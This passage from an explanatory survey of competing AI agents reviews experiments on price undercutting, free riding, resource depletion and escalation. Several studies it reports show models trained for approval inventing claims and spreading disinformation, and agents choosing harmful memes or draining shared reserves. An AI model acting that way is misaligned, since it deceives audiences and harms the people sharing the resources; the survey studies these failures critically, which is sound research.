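The other change was to add "stabilizing firms", which were instructed to keep their price above cost including overhead, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy stock cautiously. They also reviewed their own best past days before each decision. When each customer could see one firm and three of the five firms were stabilizing, bankruptcy rates were 0.20 for Gemini and 0.13 for both GPT and Claude. When each customer could see three firms, the rates for Gemini and GPT stayed above 0.80 even with three stabilizing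 firms, and Gemini's fell to 0.07 only when all five were stabilizing. When customers could see all five firms, the rate stayed above 0.65 for every model, even with five stabilizing firms.

For GPT, three stabilizing firms were no better than none in the baseline market, and possibly worse, since its rate there had been 0.67. The table suggests why. If two firms undercut the other three, they take 90% of the customers. The three firms that hold their prices get about one customer a day each and would have to charge 3 to cover their overhead, so holding their prices can bankrupt them.

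The result with all five firms visible may not show a race to the bottom. If each firm holds a sensible price but the prices differ slightly, the cheapest firm gets every customer, and the other four can run out of money without anyone selling below cost. Karten and colleagues attribute these failures to undercutting, but the bankruptcy rate alone doesn't show that undercutting caused them.

Training helped the other firms more than the instruction did. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep prices stable. By the end of training, 68% of the untrained competitors in its markets survived, up from none. This result fits a game of strategic complements, but the training markets lasted only 32 days, and most of their firms were stabilizing ones.

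### Cheap bids and poor work

Knowing more about rivals' prices can also lead agents to undercut each other. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this in a simulated freelance market, where agents could either bid for jobs or skip a round to train and do better work later. Winning bids in later rounds averaged 0.61 of the client's budget when the platform published the previous round's winning prices, compared with 0.71 when it kept them secret.

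The agents also trained less when prices were public, so the race to the bottom on price extended to quality. An agent paid a flat fee earned the same for good work as for bad, apart from the effect on its reputation. Tying pay to the quality of the work raised the clients' average utility, a score that reflects how well the market served them, from 0.31 to 0.66. The changes in price and utility held in every version of the market that Chiu and colleagues tried, but the effect on training was weaker and depended more on how reputations worked.

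Ordinary agents' bids also fell, from 0.91 of the budget to 0.67, as the weight that clients gave to price rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Undercutting could be profitable. Among eight models competing in one market, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest winning bids, averaging 0.55 of the budget, and earned the most.

### Training for approval

Accuracy is easier to cut than price, because the audience may never find out that a claim is false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", about competition that makes everyone give up things they value.

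For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches from the product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini using short biographies, each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The election version worked the same way with candidates' biographies, and the social media version with news articles. In all three, El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

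El and Zou tested the trained models against their untrained versions on new material, and had GPT-4o check each message for harmful content. In the results for text feedback below, the gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%.

| Setting and harm | Model | Gain in points | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
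| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also rose for both models. Disinformation here means any number that was not in the source. For example, one trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

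Some of the figures paired in the abstract come from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the Llama version that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7% more deceptive. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with a 189% rise in disinformation, do come from the same trained model and are the largest effect in the experiment. On the same task, Llama gained approval while its disinformation fell.

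Dishonesty also doesn't explain most of the success in sales. After training, 2.6% of Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for less than half of Llama's 5.9-point gain, unless the checker missed a great many others. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, while its sales hardly changed. The models seem to have become more persuasive in several ways, and the training did nothing to screen out dishonest tactics.

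Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they saw only the two pitches, so they had no way to learn that a phone case or watch strap was not made of the material advertised. The test shows that the pitches persuade people, but not whether people would still prefer them if they knew about the deception.

### Was it a race?

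In a race to the bottom, one rival's cut gives the next rival more reason to cut. El and Zou describe their result as a risk of such a race, but no model in their experiment responded to a rival's behavior. Each model learned from choices between two of its own messages, and the test compared it with a fixed earlier version of itself. A direct test would train a model once against an honest competitor and once against a dishonest one, then check whether training against the dishonest competitor made it more dishonest.

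Models can become more dishonest even without a competitor. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials, with no defence lawyer or rival prosecutor. A model had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. When the juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

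The pressure to make false claims came from the audience and the reward. After training, false information appeared in 73% of trials when the juror began at 50%, and in nearly all trials when the juror began at 10%. Some of the false claims may not have been deliberate, because the trained models also became worse at recognising their own false claims as false. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence that approval is a dangerous training target than that agents push one another into worse behaviour. Competition could still give the companies deploying the models a motive to train them on approval, but the experiment did not study those companies.

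### Harm that doesn't pay

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation between harm and success. Ten agents, each running on a different model, chose memes about real news events and posted them to communities modelled on the forum site Reddit. They competed for karma, the points a post earns from readers' votes. Some memes were harmful, with slurs, fabricated claims about public figures or calls for violence. The agents saw one another's scores and lost karma if they posted to the same community as a rival.

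The three agents that chose harmful memes least often, in 22–23% of rounds, took the top three places with about 69,000 to 74,000 karma. The two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, came last with about 40,000 and 32,000. Sakib and colleagues estimate that nine of the ten agents would have earned more if they had replaced their harmful memes with good harmless ones.

The ranking alone is weak evidence that restraint raises an agent's score. The two lowest-ranked agents ran on Gemma models, which in separate tests were also among the worst at describing the events correctly, so they may have ranked low for other reasons. The scoring rules are better evidence. A harmless meme posted in the right community scores 6b, where b is its basic popularity. A harmful one also scores 6b if it stays up, but moderators remove it 30% of the time, and the agent then loses 4b. Its expected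 score is 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b, half that of a harmless meme with the same basic popularity. Harmful memes had slightly higher basic popularity, but the best harmful option still had a lower expected score than the best harmless one in all 98 events.

The tournament was designed so that harmful memes would lose. The prompt disclosed the 30% removal rate and never suggested that harmful memes earned more, yet the agents kept choosing them. In separate single-agent tests, Sakib and colleagues put the agents under pressure with a higher karma target, a record of losses and a threat of elimination. Harmful choices rose in all ten models, by 15 percentage points on average. The elimination rule had the largest effect, raising harmful choices by about 9 points even when worded calmly, while simply asking for more karma did not raise them.

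The tournament also showed little sign of a race to the bottom. Agents with scores below the median chose harmful memes 37.8% of the time, and those above it 37.2%. If falling behind had led agents to choose harmful memes, those below the median should have chosen them clearly more often.

### What makes harm pay

A single inequality accounts for the difference between the two experiments. Let an honest act earn G, and let a harmful act earn H if it goes unpunished and cost F if it doesn't. If q is the chance of punishment, the harmful act pays when (1 − q)H − qF > G, which is the same as

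q < (H − G)/(H + F).

The median popularity scores in *MemeEconomy* were 874 for harmful memes and 738 for harmless ones, which makes the right-hand side about 9%. The actual removal rate was 30%, so harmful memes were a worse choice than harmless ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the simulated customers had no product description to check the pitches against, and nobody returned a product or complained. The chance of punishment was effectively zero, so a false claim only had to be slightly more attractive than the truth to succeed.

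Punishment need not come from the audience. Readers in *MemeEconomy* liked the harmful memes slightly more, but the moderators made them a bad choice. Audiences can also differ in what they reward. El and Zou repeated their experiment with customers and voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18%, as did populism in elections, by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

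More lying does not always win more customers. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived clients by default. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not improve their win rates.

Making harm unprofitable does not deter agents that ignore the incentive. When Sakib and colleagues raised the stated removal rate from 30% to 50%, harmful choices did not fall. Agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. This gives no sign of deterrence, though it doesn't show that punishment made the agents worse, since those that posted the most harmful memes also had the most removals. Harmful choices also rose by an average of 9 points across three models when the agents advised a client and had no stake of their own. A penalty could still work indirectly if users abandoned the agents that lost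 money.

Penalties during training have a more direct effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic a model used, and after 200 training steps such tactics had fallen by more than half. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training for persuasion alone continued. The penalty also limited the models' gains in persuasiveness to about 26%, much less than without it. A company whose rivals train without the penalty would therefore have a reason to drop it, which could start a race to the bottom.

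That leaves a role for a platform that all the rivals must use. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies reputation penalties of this kind for marketplace agents. A second market in *Agent Bazaar* shows that such penalties can work but can also be evaded. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of twelve used-car sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones, while buyers rated each seller after a purchase. The honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, and the fraudulent ones fell to about 0.4 or 0.5. Even with nine of the twelve identities, the operator took only 10–17% of the revenue. But whenever an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator could retire it and open a new one at 0.8. Honest sellers suffered too, because wary buyers made fewer purchases overall.

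## Free riding: shared goods and shared resources

The ratings that restrained the dishonest operator in the used-car market were a shared good. A buyer who rates a seller helps later buyers and gains nothing from it. Every buyer in that simulation left a rating, but in a real marketplace many customers don't, which is free riding by giving too little. The other form of free riding is taking too much from a shared resource, as the team of agents with a daily pool of credits did.

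In a single round, a shared-good game and a shared-resource game can be identical except for the names of the actions. But many buyers can use a shared good such as a rating, whereas a fish that one agent catches from a shared lake is gone for the others. Time also matters more for resources. If nobody contributes to a shared pot today, the agents can still fill it tomorrow. A fish stock grows back from the fish that remain, so heavy fishing in one round leaves less for later rounds, and the stock can't recover if the agents catch every fish.

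### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishment may discourage free riding, but the agents who punish have to give up some of their own resources. In the earlier example of seven agents with 20 tokens each and a common pot, an agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends up with about 15.4 more tokens than if it had joined in. Suppose the others can fine the free rider, and each token they spend takes three from it. Spending six tokens takes away 18, which is more than it gained. If the free rider responds by contributing all its tokens in the next round, each of the other six gains about 4.6.

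An agent that pays the whole fine alone spends 6 tokens and gets back 4.6 for each round the free rider then contributes, so it loses out unless the free rider contributes for at least two rounds. The five agents that paid nothing also gain 4.6 per round. The six could split the fine at one token each, but each would prefer that another agent paid its share. Economists call it second-order free riding when agents leave others to pay for punishing free riders. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player that always cooperates, which pays for the shared good but never for enforcement.

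### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents, all running on the same model, play this game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. Only members of one group could reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents paid for both from a separate allowance of 20 tokens and kept whatever they didn't spend. If all seven contributed everything, each could earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

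The agents could see everyone's contributions, sanctions and earnings, but they couldn't communicate. Their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular agent for what it did in an earlier round. The instructions explained the rules without giving the agents a goal. In the results below, a free-riding choice is a contribution of five tokens or fewer.

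| Model | Extended reasoning | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding choices | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
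| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The o1-mini agents contributed less and less until they gave nothing. One explained that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The low- and medium-effort o3-mini agents mostly gave a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens, whatever the others did. The o1-preview agents and the high-effort o3-mini agents switched between cooperating and defecting. The four models without extended reasoning kept their contributions high.

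The experiment follows a 2006 study of human players by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. People in that study contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and more than nine in ten had joined the group with sanctions by the end. The Llama agents came close to both figures but enforced cooperation differently. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. The cooperative models provide little evidence about second-order free riding, because their groups had no free riders to punish.

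Punishment can also cost more than it saves. With average contributions of 12.6, the high-effort o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 37, less than they would have had with no contributions and no sanctions. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the missing 10.5 were lost to punishment. Each token an agent spends on punishment also takes three from the target, and all four are destroyed.

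### Does reasoning erode cooperation?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning pushes models towards choices that are individually rational but bad for the group. They used GPT-4o to classify the agents' explanations of their choices. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in groups that became more cooperative than in groups that collapsed. In the collapsing groups, appeals to the Nash equilibrium were 32 points more common and arguments for free riding were 28 points more common. These differences fit the conclusion, although an agent's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

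But the models with and without extended reasoning also differ in their training, and every reasoning model in the experiment came from OpenAI. A better comparison is between o3-mini's three effort settings. As effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its rate of free riding fell from 7% to zero and then rose to 30%, so more reasoning had no consistent effect.

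Most models also had only five runs, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had one each. A run contains 105 choices, but the agents respond to one another, so a run is closer to one observation than to 105. Earnings varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 tokens for Llama and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini's average of 41.4 is not clearly different from o1-mini's 39.8. The difference in free riding is much larger, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they changed the game's settings and wording for Llama and o1-mini. The experiment is good evidence that o1-mini free rides in this game, but weak evidence that reasoning is the cause.

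The models are also old, since the tests ran between January and March 2025. When Tewolde and colleagues told more recent models to maximise their own points, the models defected in one-round dilemmas with or without extended reasoning. The different instructions may explain part of the contrast. The older models were given no goal, and those without extended reasoning tended to act as if the goal was to help the group. An agent working for a principal usually has a goal, often a selfish one.

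Recent models also free ride when their partners are generous. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed different models in groups of six. Each group had to reach a target in a common pool, or its members risked losing what they had kept. Most models contributed less when their group included more Grok 4.20 agents, which contributed generously. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave less than an equal share.

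Some of this was harmless, because Gemini and Claude stopped once the pool had reached its target, when another contribution would have achieved nothing. Luna gave less from the start, while the group still needed the money, which is a clearer case of free riding. Qwen3-235B's contributions did not fall this way, and a single Grok agent was enough to help five Qwen agents succeed in most games. One agent's contributions could partly replace another's, so a generous agent could either rescue the group or let the others give less.

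### How much a resource can sustain

In a standard model of a renewable resource, a stock S with capacity K and growth rate r grows by rS(1 − S/K) each round. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because there is little to grow from, and when it is near capacity, because there is little room left. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half of capacity. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round without running the stock down.

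With a capacity of 60 and a growth rate of 0.611, the numbers are as follows.

| Stock | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per round | 0 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0 |

Suppose the stock starts at 30 and the users take 11 units a round. At first they take less than two units more than the stock grows, so the loss is easy to miss. But a smaller stock grows more slowly, so the gap widens. The stock falls below 20 after five rounds and runs out in the tenth.

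GovSim, a simulation published by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, was an early test of whether groups of language-model agents could manage this problem. The agents shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and had to limit their catch to keep it from collapsing. Most groups failed, but a collapse alone doesn't show why. The agents may have understood the danger and decided that restraint wouldn't benefit them, or they may not have planned far enough ahead.

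### Draining an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, designed an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Four copies of one model managed electricity for four users. Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy by day and needed 10 kWh at night. An agent could store its surplus in a private battery or add it to a shared reserve. At night it could switch off some demand, use its battery and request the rest from the reserve. Even after storing all their surplus, the four agents together needed another 11 kWh a night. If the reserve fell short, they had to use the utility grid.

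Each agent was instructed to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could see how full the reserve was and how much energy it was due to gain, but not one another's withdrawals. They couldn't communicate, and they weren't told that the run would end after 24 rounds.

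The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30, the level at which it grew fastest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and changed only the growth rate. The figures below show how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, as a share averaged over all rounds and then over ten runs.

| Model | Peak growth 13.75 kWh | Peak growth 11 kWh | Peak growth 10 kWh | Peak growth 9.17 kWh |
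|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when peak growth could cover the 11 kWh they needed, and all three ran it down when it couldn't. At the lowest growth rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents bore the consequences themselves, because they had to use grid energy, at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

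The agents could have avoided this even at the lowest growth rate. They could have kept the reserve at 30 kWh by giving up a combined total of about 1.8 kWh a night, a sixth of what they needed from it. GPT's requests exceeded peak growth by only 4% over the first 12 rounds. Because the reserve grew more slowly as it shrank, this small excess was enough to empty it in all ten GPT runs.

At the lowest growth rate, high reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

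### Short-sightedness or a tragedy of the commons?

On Hardin's common pasture, adding animals is each herdsman's best choice even if they can all see that the pasture will be ruined, so better planning by each herdsman would not save it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether the energy reserve posed the same problem by calculating what four purely self-interested optimisers would do. Each optimiser chose the best plan for itself, given the other three's plans. The results depended on the discount factor, the number an optimiser multiplies a benefit's value by for each round it has to wait. Service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as service now with a discount factor of 0.95, and about 35% as much with 0.90.

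With a discount factor of 0.95, the self-interested optimisers kept the reserve at or above half of capacity in all four conditions. At 0.90, they drained it in the two scarce conditions, with average shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582. Grok's results were almost identical to the optimisers' at 0.90, while GPT's and Gemini's matched discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92.

An optimiser at 0.95 ignores the harm it does to the other three, but its own later losses are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. The language-model agents had instructions to keep their own service running as long as possible, and their choices undermined that goal. They resemble the agents on the crowded road, who could also have served their own users better. In the textbook tragedy, by contrast, each user of the resource is already doing the best it can for itself.

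This doesn't mean the models have a discount factor of around 0.90. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out, limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. The optimisers were also simplified. They could only use fixed fractions for contributions, requests and demand reduction, and they planned for an endless future, while the real runs stopped after 24 rounds.

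Only a small difference separates the two explanations. Self-interested optimisers preserved the reserve at 0.94 but drained it at 0.90, so a principal who cares little about later rounds could still face the tragedy of the commons. If the agents are short-sighted, forecasts of how today's withdrawals affect later supply might help. If their principals care little about the future, quotas or fines are more promising. The experiment tested none of these remedies.

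### Agents that write their own laws

Agents can set quotas and fines themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim so that five agents sharing a lake could write laws as short computer programs. After each round of fishing, the agents held a discussion and proposed laws. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation and showed voters a preview of its effects. Laws that won a majority ran automatically in every later round, so no agent had to give up its own resources to enforce them. This removed the second-order problem.

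The fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity. A lake with room for 100 fish could therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely. Each agent needed seven a round, or 35 for the group, and could use its savings to cover a poor catch. An agent that ran out of savings starved and was permanently out of the game. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each percentage covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

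| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is uncertain. It would be statistically significant as a single comparison (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Almost half the groups without laws failed, even though the lake could give each agent ten fish a round, three more than it needed.

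Under fatal scarcity, the lake could eventually feed only four agents. The group could avoid starvation only by removing someone or drawing on savings. Rehm counted a run as a success even if the group exiled members, as long as nobody starved.

The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named someone to be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 exile proposals that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

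This looks like free riding, since the group needs a member to leave and no member wants to be the one who does. But self-interest is only part of the explanation, because even agents who would have stayed voted for these laws only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for agents facing removal.

Agents' votes depended heavily on how a law was presented. Rehm varied when an exile law would take effect. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal came later and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed law's summary mentioned the removal in their explanations, so voters had not simply missed what it would do. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest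 lowered it to 2.5%. Because the votes change this much with the wording, they are weak evidence of a stable attitude to sacrifice.

Extended reasoning raised the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did a shared treasury that started with 100 units. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning survived by removing members, while ten of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five agents. Letting one agent pass laws alone produced a 15% success rate, which was not significantly better than majority voting.

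Extended reasoning therefore helped Rehm's agents, although it appeared to harm cooperation in the token game with two groups. This may be because the tasks differ. In the token game, an agent that reasons realizes it can earn more by contributing nothing. In a shrinking fishery, it can also realize that the group is heading for collapse, and the agents have a way to bind everyone to a solution.

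### Crawlers and code-hosting sites

The clearest evidence of overuse outside the laboratory comes from web crawlers that collect AI training data. Most crawlers are probably ordinary programs, so their behavior is better evidence of their operators' incentives than of how language models make decisions.

On June 6, 2026, crawlers got past the usual defences of the small code-hosting service SourceHut (2026) and made part of it unstable. The company turned off many of the site's functions to keep the rest running, which also affected ordinary users. It narrowed the restrictions within two hours. SourceHut's incident history lists two longer crawler incidents from early 2025, with 168 and 336 hours of downtime.

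*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) gives more detailed figures for git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code. The site receives about 6 million requests a day for individual code changes, and by a rough estimate only 2% of its traffic is legitimate. Producing pages for crawlers fully occupies 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores, which is more computing than all legitimate use combined, including downloads of complete copies of the code.

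Much of this load doesn't benefit the crawlers. Anyone can download the full history of the code with a single command, but the crawlers request it page by page. They also repeatedly collect the same 1.48 million changes from 922 near-identical copies of the project. A better-designed crawler would get the data faster and put less strain on the site.

The crawlers are still closer to Hardin's herdsmen than the energy agents were. Ryabitsev describes swarms that hit a site until it fails, move on to another, and come back once it has recovered. An operator with many other sites to visit loses little from one outage, and holding back its own crawlers wouldn't save a site that others keep flooding.

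Defending against crawlers burdens everyone. Git.kernel.org makes visitors' devices solve a small computing puzzle before they can enter the site. This drove the crawlers away at first, but after a few months they returned, able to solve it. A harder puzzle also worked for only a few months, and took several seconds to solve on a phone. The site is now removing features to give crawlers fewer pages to request. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes deciding not to rebuild a personal code server and relying on the large hosting sites instead.

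git.kernel.org is usually still fast. According to Ryabitsev, its outages come less often from crawlers than from badly designed automated testing systems, which may download a large project to 20 machines at the same time. These systems also overuse a shared resource, but they need not involve AI.

Coding agents are also adding to the load on these services. In August 2026, SourceHut announced that it would ban new projects written with generative AI. It said such projects tend to use far more resources than others, but gave politics and ethics as its main reasons.

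A large company can add capacity. GitHub, the largest code host, had repeated outages in April 2026, and its chief technology officer blamed unexpectedly heavy use by AI agents. In *AI load breaks GitHub*, Gergely doubts that this fully explains the outages, because the load had grown about 3.5-fold in two years and other companies had coped better with rapid growth. GitHub had another outage in August after traffic reached a new peak, as Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. By late October it had added 4 million processor cores during the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Monthly code changes had risen sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion. A volunteer with one server can't add capacity in this way, so growth in demand that a large company can plan for can force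 the volunteer to end the service.

### Idle agents in teams

Agents working for the same principal can also leave work to one another. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, encountered this in experiments with large teams of coding agents. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, says the project ran hundreds of agents at once. In an early version, agents of equal rank had to lock shared information before changing it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

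After Cursor removed the locks, the agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project. Cursor responded by giving the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

This resembles free riding, but the agents shared a principal, and it isn't clear that any of them gained by leaving a hard task to another. They may have chosen small changes because those were less likely to fail. If so, assigning each task to a particular agent is a better remedy than punishing idle agents.

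A team can even do better when some of its agents are idle. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) studied teams that adjusted how they worked from experience. In one team of equally capable agents, dividing the work caused long waits, and 23.2% of sessions ran out of time. After the team adjusted, the planner did most of the work alone. The average number of active agents fell from 3.2 to 1.4, timeouts fell to 12.8%, and the team's score rose from 63.0 to 76.8.

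Sharing the work did help when it removed a bottleneck. In another team, weaker agents took over the reading for a strong one. Timeouts fell from 12.8% to 5.4%, and the score rose from 73.1 to 80.5 compared with the strong agent working alone.

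## Escalation: arms races, bidding and crises

Rivals in an escalation put in too much, unlike free riders, who put in too little. They may keep going because of money they have already spent, because they fear being attacked first, or because they hope a threat will make the other side yield. These causes need different remedies, and a gesture that calms a frightened rival may encourage one that is testing how far it can go.

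### Bidding for a dollar

The effect of sunk spending is easiest to see in the dollar auction, a game that Shubik (1971) described in *The Dollar Auction game*. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay its bid and gets nothing. Suppose A opens at 5 cents, and B and A then take turns raising the bid by 5 cents. These are some of the choices they face, in cents.

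| A's bid | B's bid | Next to choose | Result if it stops | Result if it raises and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | A | −5 | +85 |
| 15 | 10 | B | −10 | +80 |
| 45 | 50 | A | −45 | +45 |
| 95 | 100 | A | −95 | −5 |
| 105 | 100 | B | −100 | −10 |
| 295 | 300 | A | −295 | −205 |

When A raises its bid from 45 to 55 cents, the two bidders together owe $1.05 for a dollar. When A raises its bid from 95 cents to $1.05, it can no longer make a profit, but winning would cut its loss from 95 cents to 5 cents.

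The last two columns always differ by 90 cents. If the rival answers the raise, the player loses another 10 cents. One more raise is therefore worth making if the rival is more than 10% likely to stop, whether the bids stand at 20 cents or $3. Players can keep raising even if they ignore sunk costs, as textbooks advise, because each step still offers both of them a chance at a dollar for 10 cents.

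If neither player has a spending limit, it is an equilibrium for whoever is behind to stop bidding 10% of the time. The auctioneer then collects 95 cents on average, but more than a dollar in about 35% of auctions and at least $3 in about 4%. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) shows more generally that no equilibrium brings in more than the prize is worth on average. People seem to do worse than this equilibrium predicts. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" when he ran the auction at parties (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

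With known budgets, the auction can end after one bid. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) analyzes the case where both players have $2.50 and don't bid when they would do equally well by stopping. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50. A player already at $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach it, because the prize is a dollar. A rival with a lower bid would have to pay at least a dollar more to reach $2.50, so it gives up, and the $1.55 bid wins. By the same reasoning, a player at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, so a bid of 60 cents also wins. The first player should therefore open at 60 cents, for a profit of 40 cents, and the second should stay out.

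This solution works only if both players know the budgets exactly and trust each other to reason backwards from them. It doesn't protect an agent whose spending limit is secret, although the limit still caps its principal's loss. The players could also agree to stop and split the dollar, if they can talk and each expects the other to keep the deal.

### Fear of being attacked first

A state that wants peace may still attack if it expects an attack. Suppose two states have these payoffs, with the row state's shown.

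| | Other state waits | Other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −50 |
| **Strike** | 4 | −30 |

This is a stag hunt. A state does better to strike if it thinks the other state is more than 23% likely to strike. If the loss from being caught by surprise is 110 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 7%. Weapons that give a large advantage to whoever fires first can therefore make war more likely without making anyone more aggressive.

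Preparations for defence can look like preparations for attack and so make other states suspicious. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. One state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both end up with more weapons but no more security.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this mutual reaction into equations in 1919. Smith traces the idea to a common belief about the causes of that war, that armaments on one side must bring armaments on the other. In the version that students learn in Middlebury's *MATH 226* (2022), x and y are the arms spending of two nations. With g and h as the constants, the equations are

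dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

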